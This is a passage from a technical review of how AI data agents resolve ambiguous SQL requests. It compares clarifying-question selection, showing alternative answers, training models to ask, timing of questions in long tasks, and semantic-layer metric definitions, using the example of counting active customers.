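When several choices are open, the agent also has to decide which one to ask about. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, choose the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty most. A language model writes several candidate queries and gives each a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

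$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the reply minus the average entropy after it.

A request to count active customers might match four equally likely queries, which count either logged-in or paying accounts, with or without test accounts. Their entropy is 2 bits. "Should test accounts count?" splits the queries into two pairs, so either reply leaves 1 bit and the gain is 1 bit. "Do you mean accounts that logged in, without test accounts?" separates one query from the other three. A "yes" leaves no uncertainty, but a "no", which has a probability of ¾, leaves log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The expected gain is 2 − ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits, so the first question is better.

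After each reply, the system removes the queries that no longer fit, rescales the remaining probabilities and repeats the calculation. It stops when one query is likely enough or no differences remain.

Qiu and colleagues tested a method that chooses clarifying questions by expected information gain. They used 290 Spider questions for which the model gave no candidate a probability of 0.7 or more. Execution accuracy was 76.6% with the method, 73.4% with a version that treated the possible replies as equally likely, and 70.1% when clarifying questions were chosen at random. The difference between the method and random choice is about 19 of the 290 Spider questions. On Spider 2.0, adding the method to four existing systems raised their accuracy by about 3 points each. Those systems couldn't ask anything without the method, so this gain mostly measures the benefit of being able to ask at all.

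The selection of the 290 questions is a weakness because a model can be unsure about a clear question when the SQL is hard, and confident about an ambiguous one when it always takes the same interpretation. Spider's creators also tried to keep ambiguous questions out of the dataset. The accuracy tables don't include how many clarifying questions the model asked, so they can't show whether the gain in accuracy was worth the user's time.

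#### A bit is not a minute

Information gain depends only on probabilities, so it ignores how serious an error would be. Suppose an agent is 50% sure that the user wants test accounts excluded. Only ten of the 5,000 customers are test accounts, and a wrong guess would waste 1 minute. The agent is also 80% sure that "active" means logged in, but a wrong guess there would waste 30 minutes. Asking about test accounts gains 1 bit and saves half a minute on average, while asking about "active" gains 0.72 bits and saves 6 minutes on average. If each question takes 3 minutes, only the one about "active" is worth asking, even though it has the lower information gain.

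The worked example in Qiu and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. A user asks for employees "who joined after 2020 in sales", and the system has four candidate queries with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The queries differ in the starting date, whether they include the marketing department, and whether they list every column or only names and ID numbers. By the paper's formula, asking about the columns gains 0.97 bits of information, the same as asking about the date. Asking about marketing gains only 0.72 bits, though the answer could add a whole department to the list.

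Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show mathematically that information gain is a special case of the value of information, where asking questions carries no penalty and only certainty is rewarded. In their tests with GPT-5.4 mini, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty came close in correctness to REVOIR, which uses the value of information, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

An agent can avoid some unnecessary questions by running the candidate queries first. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) has the agent ask about a choice only if two queries that differ in that choice alone return different results. In the paper's example, a firm has completed orders of $60, $10 and $30 and a pending order with no recorded amount. SQL's `SUM` skips missing values, so revenue is $100 with or without pending orders, and the agent doesn't ask about them. If the pending order had a recorded amount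 of $50, revenue would be $150 with pending orders and $100 without, so the agent would have to ask whether to count them.

The test covered 120 sales tasks. Each had 16 possible queries, one for each combination of an interpretation and possible corrections to duplicate records. A system that asked about everything asked the user four questions per task, and 79% of them made no difference to the answer. The new method asked an average of 0.84 questions per task and always gave the right answer. It ran about 13 of the 16 queries for each task, which is quick on a small database but could be slow on a company's data warehouse.

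Two queries that return the same result today may return different results next month, when the data has changed. Liang and colleagues swapped two values in one column of each AmbiQT database and reran the pairs of reference queries. In 424 of 1,206 cases, two queries that had returned the same result before the swap returned different results after it. An agent that sets up a monthly report should therefore ask a clarifying question or state its assumption, even if the results currently match.

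### How a system notices an open choice

All these calculations start from a list of interpretations, which the agent has to find itself. It can prompt a model to name the ambiguities in the question, or sample several queries and look for differences.

*Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026) compares prompting and sampling on 300 tasks from BIRD-Interact with 1,550 annotated ambiguities. Prompting used one call, in which the model received the question, the schema and the documentation with the instruction "List every ambiguity you can identify". Sampling used one call to generate ten different interpretations as SQL and a second to compare them and write clarifying questions. The table shows the share of ambiguities that these questions covered, as a range across three open models.

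| What is unclear | Cases | Prompting | Sampling | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operation or ranking ("top") | 171 | 86–95% | 74–89% | 92–97% |
| Which column or table a word means | 157 | 80–91% | 56–86% | 90–97% |
| Sort direction | 130 | 58–68% | 43–53% | 61–75% |
| Type of join | 69 | 20–38% | 40–86% | 48–89% |
| Missing values | 108 | 17–23% | 28–38% | 38–41% |
| Whether to count duplicates | 20 | 10–15% | 10–22% | 13–25% |
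| Rounding | 115 | 5–10% | 4–15% | 9–19% |
| All 1,550 | 1,550 | 57–63% | 53–66% | 66–72% |

Prompting works better for ambiguities visible in the wording, and sampling works better for those involving joins and missing values, which a model has to settle when it writes the SQL. In one task about museum artifacts, prompting produced a question about which priority score to use, while sampling produced one about records with no match in a related table. Combining the methods takes three calls and finds more ambiguities than either alone. Both are poor at detecting ambiguity about whether to count duplicates, though 20 cases are too few for a reliable rate.

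Even together, the methods missed 28–34% of the ambiguities. Some of these misses are due to scoring, since the benchmark credits each clarifying question with only one ambiguity even if the reply would settle two. Others are harmless, because most managers would rather not be asked about details like rounding. The sampled queries differed on rounding in 44% of the tasks where it was an annotated ambiguity, but the model seldom asked about it.

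Finding more ambiguities didn't help agents much. When Liu and Erdelt gave agents the questions found by prompting, their scores on the benchmark rose by 2 to 7 points. Adding the questions found by sampling changed the scores by less than one point. The benchmark treats the choices that sampling finds as non-critical, and it limits questions so tightly that agents can't ask about most of them. The combined list had about ten questions per task. At three minutes each, asking them all would take about 30 minutes, as much time as was lost to the wrong answer in the earlier example, so an agent still has to decide which ones matter.

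#### When every sample agrees

Sampling can reveal an ambiguity only if the model sometimes takes the other interpretation. If each sample has probability *s* of taking it, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent samples is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten samples, this is 89% if *s* is 0.2 but only 18% if *s* is 0.02. Xu and colleagues' models often repeated one interpretation across five samples. Liu and Erdelt also got near-duplicates when they set the model to vary its output little, so they raised the variation and explicitly asked for different interpretations.

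Repetition also distorts the agent's estimate of the time lost by answering without asking. Suppose managers mean "paying" half the time, but the model writes that query in only 2% of samples. If the agent treats 2% as the probability of being wrong, it estimates that answering without asking will lose 0.6 minutes on average, when the true figure is 15. The 2% is evidence of how the model tends to write queries, which may differ from what the company's managers mean.

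Sometimes the model doesn't know the other interpretation. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) distinguishes the answers that a question allows from those that a particular model can find. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model that knows only one of the films can't find the second answer. A data agent has the same problem if the finance team has its own rule for active customers and nobody has given the agent that rule. Better prompts can help when a model knows an interpretation but leaves it out, whereas a rule that exists only inside the company has to come from its documents or staff.

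### Whether the user can answer

A question is worth little if the user doesn't know the answer. In a study of software repair, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from 500 bug reports and let a model ask questions before a coding agent started work. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the missing information, which was true of only 37% of GPT-5's questions. Some real users would know more than their reports contain, and others less.

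The questions users could answer tended to be about things they could see or look up, such as the Python version or an error message, while those they couldn't answer were often about the program's internal workings. Managers can have the same trouble with a data agent's questions, especially if the agent derives them by comparing SQL queries. Most managers won't understand "Should I use a left join or an inner join?", but the agent can settle the same choice by asking "Should customers without orders count as zero?"

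Success levelled off as agents asked more questions, and users could answer a smaller share of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions. A coding agent using this model solved 36.8% of 250 tasks after an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 35.6% after 5.1 when GPT-5 asked the questions and 22.4% with no questions.

When the researchers left answerability out of the training, success fell to 24.4%. They take this as evidence that unanswerable questions do harm, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. An earlier version of the model solved just 24.2% of the tasks, even though its share of answerable questions was higher, at 38%. Answerability alone therefore can't explain the difference in success, and what the questions are about must matter too.

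The example can also include the risk that the user can't answer. Let *a* be the probability that the user can answer, and suppose the agent otherwise falls back on a stated assumption. At *p* = 0.8, the expected loss from asking is 3 + 3.3(1 − *a*) minutes. If *a* were 0.37, as in the software study, this would be 5.1 minutes, compared with 3.3 for stating the assumption straight away. Asking loses less time only if the user can answer more than 91% of the time. If an undetected error wastes 300 minutes, a 10% chance of getting an answer is enough to justify asking.

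A manager may also give a wrong answer, for instance by choosing "paying" without knowing that the sales team counts logins. If one reply in ten is wrong and nobody notices, asking takes an average of 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 6 minutes, the same as answering without asking at *p* = 0.8.

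## Tests of asking, showing alternatives and training models to ask

In the made-up example, showing two labelled answers took less of the user's time than asking which one the user meant. Xu and colleagues built and tested a method called Decide-Then-Answer that works this way. It relies on their finding that models can usually compute an interpretation they left out if someone asks for it specifically.

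### Decide first, then answer

The method has five steps:

1. One call to the model lists the interpretations of the request and writes each one out as a complete request that allows only that interpretation.
2. If the list has a single entry, a second call answers it and the method stops.
3. If the list is longer, the model answers each interpretation in its own call, up to a maximum of four.
4. A program runs every query on the database, drops those that fail and keeps only one copy of identical results.
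5. The user sees the first answer, with the others beside it as alternatives.

Suppose the first call lists three rules for counting the six accounts, all excluding test accounts: those that logged in during March, those paying on 31 March, and those that meet both conditions. The manager then sees 4 as the answer, with 3 and 2 beside it. But step 4 can hide a rule that gives the same number as another. "Logged in, without test accounts" and "paying on 31 March, with test accounts" both give 4, so the manager would see only one of them, even though they could give different numbers in April.

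Xu and colleagues developed the method on 60 AMBROSIA questions and tested it on 150 others, 90 of them ambiguous, and on 111 of their own request sets. They compared it with four other ways of answering. "Single answer" returns one query and states its interpretation. "All in one call" asks the model for every interpretation at once, and "three samples" does that three times. "Disambiguate first", the method from *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, rewrites every request as a list of short questions and answers each. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, then GPT-6 Sol.

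| Method | AMBROSIA: all interpretations returned (of 90) | Request sets: both returned (of 111) | Precision, AMBROSIA | Precision, request sets | Calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 9 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 65% / 65% | 98% / 83% | 1 |
| All in one call | 26 / 18 | 64 / 47 | 49% / 61% | 95% / 83% | 1 |
| Three samples | 31 / 24 | 72 / 60 | 49% / 59% | 92% / 83% | 3 |
| Disambiguate first | 30 / 54 | 10 / 35 | 47% / 44% | 19% / 67% | 5.3–8.0 |
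| Decide-Then-Answer | 32 / 37 | 78 / 62 | 63% / 67% | 96% / 94% | 2.5–3.1 |

For clear requests, precision is the share of returned queries that are correct, so a method loses precision if it adds unnecessary alternatives.

With both models combined, Decide-Then-Answer returned every interpretation for 29 percentage points more of the ambiguous AMBROSIA questions than the single answer did, and for 63 points more of the open request sets. The single answer was bound to score zero on the request sets because a single query can't return two different results. A fairer comparison is with a model that gives all its interpretations in one call, over which the gain is about 14 points on AMBROSIA and 13 on the request sets.

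Precision on clear requests didn't fall measurably compared with giving a single answer. It changed by −0.3 points on AMBROSIA and +4.4 on the request sets, where all of the gain came from GPT-6 Sol. The first step found no open choice in 86–90% of the specific requests, so each of those got one answer.

Xu and colleagues added that first step to the "disambiguate first" method to isolate the step's effect. On AMBROSIA, coverage stayed about the same, but precision rose by 14 points. Deciding first seems to help mainly by sparing users pointless alternatives. The combined version also found more interpretations than Decide-Then-Answer, though it made more than twice as many calls. It might suit users who must not miss an interpretation.

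Even Decide-Then-Answer missed at least one interpretation in 37% of the open request sets and 62% of the ambiguous AMBROSIA questions, and a manager who sees two answers might reasonably assume they cover every interpretation.

#### Compared with a clarifying question

A second experiment added a simulated user with one interpretation of the question in mind. If the first response didn't show the result for that interpretation, the user stated the interpretation in one more turn, and the model answered again. With the clarifying-question method, the model asked a question whenever the first step of Decide-Then-Answer found an open choice.

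| Decide-Then-Answer compared with | User turns saved per 100 requests | Additional correct outcomes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question, AMBROSIA | 35.0 | 9.1 |
| Clarifying question, request sets | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Single answer, AMBROSIA | 14.9 | 12.6 |
| Single answer, request sets | 22.1 | 6.1 |

The AMBROSIA figures assume that one question in five is ambiguous. Asking adds at most one turn per question here, so the 20 ambiguous questions in every 100 can account for at most 20 of the 35 saved turns. The other 15 or more must come from clear questions, presumably ones that the first step misclassified as ambiguous. When an agent makes that mistake, a clarifying question adds a turn for the user, whereas an unneeded alternative only takes a moment to read.

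More conversations also ended with the right answer, because a user who has already seen it doesn't need a second query that could go wrong. The method needed 1.1 to 1.5 more model calls per request, which is a small expense if a call costs less than a minute of a manager's time.

Xu and colleagues rebuilt the single-answer and clarifying-question methods from the documentation of commercial products and did not run the products themselves. Their simulated user always recognises the intended interpretation, whereas a real manager may overlook a wrong definition, which takes one fewer turn but leaves the error uncorrected. The turn count also excludes the time spent reading several answers.

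### Add a clause, don't rewrite the request

After the user picks an interpretation, the agent has to combine it with the original request. Many systems have a language model write a new, self-contained question. Xu and colleagues instead keep the request word for word and add the choice as one clause, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration."

They compared the two approaches on 363 interpretations drawn at random from their request sets. The four models from the original experiment wrote SQL from four versions of each request:

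- the original specific request
- the open request with a clause added
- a rewrite of the open request that states one interpretation
- a standalone question, written with the standard prompt from LangChain, a software library for building applications with language models

The models got 80.7% of the interpretations right with the added clause, about as many as with the original specific requests. Accuracy was 8.5 points lower with the rewrite and 10.5 points lower with the standalone question. The smaller models, Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, had the largest drops.

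The rewrites usually preserved the user's choice. When a model got an interpretation right from the original request but wrong from a rewrite, the rewrite had dropped the choice in only 12% of cases. In the rest, it had lost something else, most often a formula, an output column or a join. Suppose a manager asks for active customers by region, with each region's share of the total, and then picks "logged in during March" to define "active". The rewrite "How many customers in each region logged in during March?" keeps the definition but drops the shares. The manager has just chosen the definition, so they are likely to check it and may overlook the missing shares.

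Xu and colleagues added the comparisons with the clause after looking at half of the results, which makes the exact significance levels less trustworthy. The request sets are also unusually detailed, so rewriting a request can lose more information. But the difference was similar on 85 ordinary BIRD questions, where a simulated user added a sentence such as "If several rows tie at the cut-off, return all of them." Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol answered 58.2% of these questions correctly with the added sentence and 47.6% with a standalone question.

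### How to put the question

An agent sometimes still has to ask. For example, "active customers in March" has ten interpretations, which is more than Decide-Then-Answer will show. Human experts often need to ask too. *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) cites a dataset of 2,459 conversations in which people asked SQL experts for queries. In 31.9% of the conversations, at least one request needed clarification.

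#### Multiple choice

*AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents AmbiSQL, a system that asks multiple-choice questions. A language model looks for ambiguous phrases using a list of seven kinds of ambiguity, each with examples. One sample question is how many drivers born after the end of the Vietnam War have been ranked second. The system offers two dates for the end of the war, 29 March 1973 and 30 April 1975. It also asks which column "ranked" refers to, with a short description of the candidates.

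Every question also has an "Abstain" option, which skips the question if the user considers it irrelevant, and an "Others" option, which lets the user type an answer that isn't on the list. The user can also add a condition, such as requiring the drivers to be German. AmbiSQL then checks the request again, because an answer or a new condition can introduce another ambiguity.

The options spare users from working out what the database contains, and users can choose "Abstain" if they can't answer. However, AmbiSQL then rewrites the request, the step that lost details in Xu and colleagues' test. Ding and colleagues present the system as a demonstration with 40 sample questions and don't report its accuracy or a user study.

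#### Showing what each option returns

AIR, the system by Yin and colleagues, includes the result of each interpretation in its clarifying question. One model call proposes the most likely interpretation. Another receives it and looks for a different one that the wording also supports, repeating the search until it finds no more or the total reaches five. AIR then runs a query for each interpretation and asks the user only if the results differ.

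In their example, a user asks for "$150 wellness programs and day spas". AIR's question shows that two places match if the price applies to both groups, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. Users can therefore see how the interpretation changes the results, even if they have never thought about the grammar. The search for rival interpretations is slow, taking more than half of the roughly 40 seconds needed for a request with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yin and colleagues didn't test the wording of the questions on users.

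For the six accounts, a poor clarifying question would be:

> Should I filter on `accounts.status` or join `accounts` to `logins`?

The manager would have to know the tables and guess how each option affects the number. A better question is:

> Which accounts should count as active in March? I have left out one test account.
>
> - Accounts that logged in during March: 4
> - Accounts that were paying on 31 March: 3
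> - Accounts that did both: 2
> - Another rule, or not sure

The better question describes the options in business terms and shows what each one changes. It also states an assumption about the test account, so the agent doesn't have to ask a second question. If the user answers "not sure", the agent should look for an official definition or ask someone else. Asking this way is almost the same as showing several answers, except that the agent doesn't put one of them first.

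Showing the numbers can bias the choice, because a manager whose bonus depends on active customers has a reason to pick 4. If other people will rely on the figure, the agent may do better to describe the rules and give the number only after the manager has chosen a rule.

#### Comparing candidate queries on a map

PleaSQLarify, a system by Chan and colleagues, shows the user many candidate queries at once. GPT-4o writes up to 50 queries for a request, and the system groups those that return similar results. Each query appears on a map as a small grid in the shape of its result table, so a query that returns one long column looks different from one that returns a wide table.

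Next to the map, the system shows a feature that some of the queries share, such as a column or filter, and the user accepts or rejects it. The system removes the queries that don't match the user's decision, regroups the rest and proposes another feature. It chooses each feature by expected information gain. In simulations on AMBROSIA, this method often took three to five decisions to leave only queries with equivalent results, fewer than the simpler methods that Chan and colleagues tested.

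They then tried the interface with 12 computer science graduate students and professionals who all knew some SQL. In sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, each participant worked on five ambiguous questions about small film databases. For each question, participants described one plausible interpretation. They then had to identify the groups of queries, explain how the groups differed and find the query that matched their interpretation. Participants completed 84.4% of these 180 subtasks, counting partial solutions.

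Four of the 12 participants said they hadn't noticed that a question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One of them realised that films "lasting 2 hours" could mean films of exactly two hours or of more than two. Five participants found a query they liked better than the one they first had in mind. But seven failed at least once to find their own interpretation and reached a different one that satisfied them. Some felt constrained by the initial set of candidates, and one described the task as "validating more, rather than being in control".

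Participants rated the system 5.9 out of 7 for helping them recognise several interpretations, compared with ordinary use of a language model. The study had no control group, so this comparison depends on their memory of other tools. It also doesn't show whether a manager could use the interface, because the features are pieces of SQL.

### Training models to ask

All these systems add steps around a model that tends to answer at once. That tendency may come partly from training. In ordinary preference training, people or other models compare two replies to the same message, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Suppose one reply to "How many active customers did we have in March?" is "5" and the other is "Do you mean customers who logged in or customers who were paying?" A rater who means "logged in", or who doesn't notice the ambiguity, will probably prefer the number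 because it looks complete, while the question doesn't yet give the user anything. Over many comparisons like this, the model can learn to answer instead of asking.

The result changes if raters judge the finished conversation. If half of users mean one definition and half mean another, answering at once satisfies half of them, while asking first can satisfy all of them but takes one more turn. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) took their preference labels from simulated later turns, according to *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). CollabLLM, another 2025 method, included later turns in the reward.

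Researchers can also train a model to show alternatives. IntentRL, the small model that Saparina and Lapata trained on AMBROSIA, always writes five queries. Yin and colleagues compared it with AIR on a set of questions that included clear ones. IntentRL returned every expected result for 82% of questions, compared with 76% for AIR. But it returned more distinct results than there were interpretations for 76% of questions, compared with 33% for AIR, and exactly the right set for 20%, compared with 49% for AIR. A reward for finding interpretations can therefore teach a model to produce too many, just as a reward for asking could teach it to ask too much.

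#### Rewarding only the difference a question makes

A good outcome after a question doesn't prove that the question helped, because the agent might have succeeded without it. CLEAT, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, is a training method that measures the difference directly. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal, it runs the agent several times. In some runs, the agent first has to ask a particular question. In the others, it proceeds as it likes and may still ask something on its own. If *U* is the score for the task, the estimated value of the question is

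$$\hat g = \bar U_{\text{ask}} - \bar U_{\text{proceed}},$$

the average score with the question minus the average score without it.

Suppose a data agent gets "active customers" right in nine of ten runs if it first asks for the definition, and in five of ten if it doesn't. Asking raises the success rate by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is the value of the question. If the agent later learns to show the right answers side by side, it may succeed in nine of ten runs without asking, and the value of the question falls to zero. A reward based only on the final outcome would still credit the question in nine of ten runs.

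CLEAT uses these differences to train the agent to choose useful questions and act on the replies, and to train a small separate model, the controller, to predict a question's value from the conversation so far. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is positive. Because a question's value changes as the agent improves, CLEAT collects new runs throughout training. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller during training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they checked.

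They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it in ten settings from four benchmarks, which included travel planning, customer service and requests with missing details. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten. The size of the gain varied a great deal:

| Setting | Untrained model | Best other method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Judging whether an instruction needs clarification | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
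| Questions with missing information | 38.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The telecom difference is well within the variation between training runs, and several others are also small. The two large gains provide the main evidence for the method.

The second row of the table measures whether the agent asks when it needs to, rather than how often it asks. If half of 100 instructions are incomplete, an agent that always asks catches all 50 incomplete ones but is right about whether to ask only half the time. Huang and colleagues report both measures on a benchmark called IN3. One method, CLEAT, asked on 85.6% of the incomplete instructions and correctly judged whether to ask on 84.0% of all instructions. Other methods with similar rates of asking varied widely in how well they judged whether to ask.

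Ordinary training on task outcomes left this judgment almost unchanged, at 66.1%. It reached 70.0% when the model could choose from the same list of possible questions that CLEAT uses. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how CLEAT assigns value to questions and trains on them.

Even so, CLEAT recovered every missing detail in only 34.9% of the questions with missing information. On those questions, its accuracy advantage over ordinary outcome training fell from 8.7 points with the 4-billion-parameter model to 2.1 with an 8-billion-parameter version, so the benefit for the much larger models behind current data agents is uncertain.

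None of the benchmarks involves SQL, and all the users were simulated. CLEAT counts a user's time only if the benchmark penalizes questions. Otherwise, the controller asks a question whenever it predicts a gain, however small. A company would have to subtract the cost of the manager's time from that gain, as in the value-of-information calculation.

### When in a long task to ask

A data agent can correct a misunderstanding in seconds if it has written only one query, but it may have much more to redo if it has spent an hour on a quarterly report. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes 30 steps to build a table by calendar quarter before discovering that the user meant fiscal quarters.

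To measure how quickly missing details lose their value, the study removed them from tasks and supplied them later. The 84 incomplete tasks came from three benchmarks, and the agents used four models from late 2025. The missing detail arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the same model needed for the full version of the task. The agents couldn't ask for the detail, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed it was missing.

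The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use online tools and data sources, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software repairs.

| Missing detail | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source or other input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
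| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source or other input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Rule or threshold, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal early recovered almost all of the lost performance, but most of that benefit was gone 30% of the way through the task. A missing input mattered less at first, and learning it still helped slightly at the halfway point. The samples are small, with 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs.

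The results do not support, as a general rule, the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, even a goal that arrived 90% of the way through a task raised success from 46% to 71%. Some of those tasks take only one step, so all five clarification times coincide, which reduces the measured differences between them. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, agents succeeded so rarely that timing made little measurable difference.

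Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models decide when to ask, in 100 TheAgentCompany sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask too late about goals. This is plausible, but the evidence that such questions need to come early is mainly from MCP-Atlas, while the the models' timing was observed on TheAgentCompany.

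A missing definition of "active customer" is most like a missing rule, and only SWE-Bench Pro has usable results for that case. In those tests, clarification helped less the later it came, but it still helped 90% of the way through a task. An agent can also ask too early, before it has read documentation that would answer the question. For a long report on active customers, a sensible time to ask is therefore after the agent has looked for a definition and before it builds tables that depend on one.

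## Metric definitions and tests of semantic layers

An agent can look up what "active customer" means only if somebody has written it down. A company can settle the meaning in advance by recording one definition in a semantic layer and giving it to every agent, dashboard and analyst.

### One definition of active customers

Suppose the software firm with six accounts adopts the strictest of the ten interpretations. In a semantic layer, the entry might look like this:

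```yaml
active_customers:
  description: Non-test accounts that logged in during the month
    and were paying on its last day
  formula: COUNT(DISTINCT logins.account_id)
  counting_unit: account
  time_column: logins.login_date
  period: calendar month
  filters:
    - accounts.is_test = FALSE
    - accounts.paid_from <= month_end
    - accounts.paid_until IS NULL OR accounts.paid_until > month_end
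  group_by: [region, plan]
  owner: finance
  approved_on: 2026-01-12
  version: 2
```

Most of these fields follow a sample in *GROUND* (2026), which presents a business analytics system and uses car dealers' repair orders as its example. The owner field identifies whom to ask about the rule, and the approval date and version show which rule produced an old number.

When a manager types "How many active customers did we have in March?", the agent matches "active customers" to the entry and "March" to March 2026. It then requests that metric for that month without writing any SQL. The layer combines the formula with the filters and generates the query:

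```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT l.account_id)
FROM logins l
JOIN accounts a ON a.account_id = l.account_id
WHERE l.login_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'
  AND a.is_test = FALSE
  AND a.paid_from <= '2026-03-31'
  AND (a.paid_until IS NULL OR a.paid_until > '2026-03-31')
```

The database returns 2, for accounts A and E. The agent can include the description and version number in its answer, so the manager also sees what the answer assumes and that someone has approved that assumption.

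The agent still has to interpret the manager's words. If the layer also contains a metric called `paying_customers`, the agent might choose that one and return 3. The SQL would be correct and the definition official, but the manager would have the wrong number. With a layer, the agent therefore makes some of its silent choices when it selects a metric instead of when it calculates one. It helps to have a short list of metrics with distinct names.

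A layer can also record that a definition is missing. The sample in *GROUND* has an entry for customer lifetime value that reads "Not defined in the semantic layer. Do not invent a formula." Sullutrone and colleagues found that models often invent one when asked questions that depend on a missing rule.

### Generating the query or reading a document

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes two forms of semantic layer. In the runtime form, software turns a request for a metric into SQL, as in the example above, and returns an error if the metric doesn't exist. In the context form, the layer is a document of metric definitions for the agent to consult. The agent writes the SQL itself, so it can still omit a filter or ignore the document.

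Some systems combine a semantic layer with SQL written by the agent. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes QUVI, an agent that ranked first on the Spider 2.0 leaderboard in February 2026. Its semantic layer generates SQL but can't express every query, so the agent typically requests several pieces of SQL, reads them and writes the final query itself. The agent can omit an approved filter when it writes that final query.

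*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2027) tested how much it matters whether an agent only reads the definitions or also has its plan checked against them. Some of the researchers work for a company, Omaha AIGC, and their system is already in commercial use. They wrote 606 requests about World Bank development data and US air-quality measurements, of which 58 needed clarification and 92 were unanswerable. In one condition, a model read the definitions and wrote SQL. In the other, it used the same definitions to write a plan, and software checked the plan against the definitions and then turned it into SQL.

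| Use of the same definitions | Requests handled correctly | Wrong results among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads them and writes SQL | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| Software checks the plan and generates the SQL | 95.9% | 5.5% |

The gap is large, but the second condition changes several things at once, including how the agent decides whether to answer, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of having software generate the SQL.

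In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), independent researcher Ye measured that benefit more directly, using questions about a payment company's fees. The fee table follows an unusual convention in which an empty field means that a rule applies to every value. Ye wrote definitions from the company's manual and gave them to four models as entries to look up. Ye also turned the same definitions into ready-made database views, which gave the correct answer to all 176 hard questions they covered.

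On those 176 questions, the models that read the definitions and wrote their own SQL scored 39, 37, 26 and 5 points lower than the views, from the weakest model to the strongest. For a strong enough model, reading a definition may therefore work nearly as well as having software apply it. The views also answered none of the other 156 hard questions, which a model with the written definitions could attempt.

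Ye ran a control in which the agent kept its lookup tools but the definitions contained no text. Restoring the text raised accuracy on the hard questions by 26 to 36 points, so most of the benefit came from the content. The way the agent accessed the definitions also mattered. When Ye pasted the manual into the prompt, the models' SQL included every required fee condition in only 3–9% of cases, compared with 39–98% when the models could look up one rule at a time.

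### Approval and conflicts between departments

Somebody has to decide which definition goes into the layer. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) gives the example of broadband companies whose billing and network departments report different subscriber counts. Both can be right, since one department may count billed accounts and the other connected lines.

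A company can resolve such a conflict by choosing one official count or by keeping both under different names, such as `billed_accounts` and `connected_lines`. Keeping both is more accurate if the departments need different numbers, but it leaves the question "How many subscribers do we have?" ambiguous. The agent should then show both counts or ask which one the user means, unless the company has also chosen a default meaning for "subscribers".

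Patel and colleagues suggest giving definitions different scopes, so that a team can keep its own version alongside the company's. An agent could then use the sales team's definition of "churn" for a sales manager without asking which one they meant. But the sales manager and the finance director would get different numbers for the same question, which is the problem a shared layer is supposed to solve. The agent would have to state which team's definition it used.

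Whoever writes a definition also makes choices that can affect the whole company and that the approver may not notice. Ye's definitions cover 14 metrics, and seven of the descriptions contain a sentence beginning "INTERPRETATION", which marks a point that the manual left open. An approver can check those sentences first.

Experts can't practically write every entry in a large semantic layer. *UniDataAgent* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the telecom company China Unicom in which a model drafts definitions from database descriptions and business documents, and another agent tests the drafts on typical business questions. The paper recommends that experts approve the unresolved entries and those with a large effect. This saves time, but a person may never review a draft that looks settled.

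### When a definition changes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, has had guidance on such metrics since 2020. The text, in the Federal Register (2020), lists "active customers" among its examples. The SEC generally expects a company that reports such a metric to include:

- a clear definition and the method of calculation
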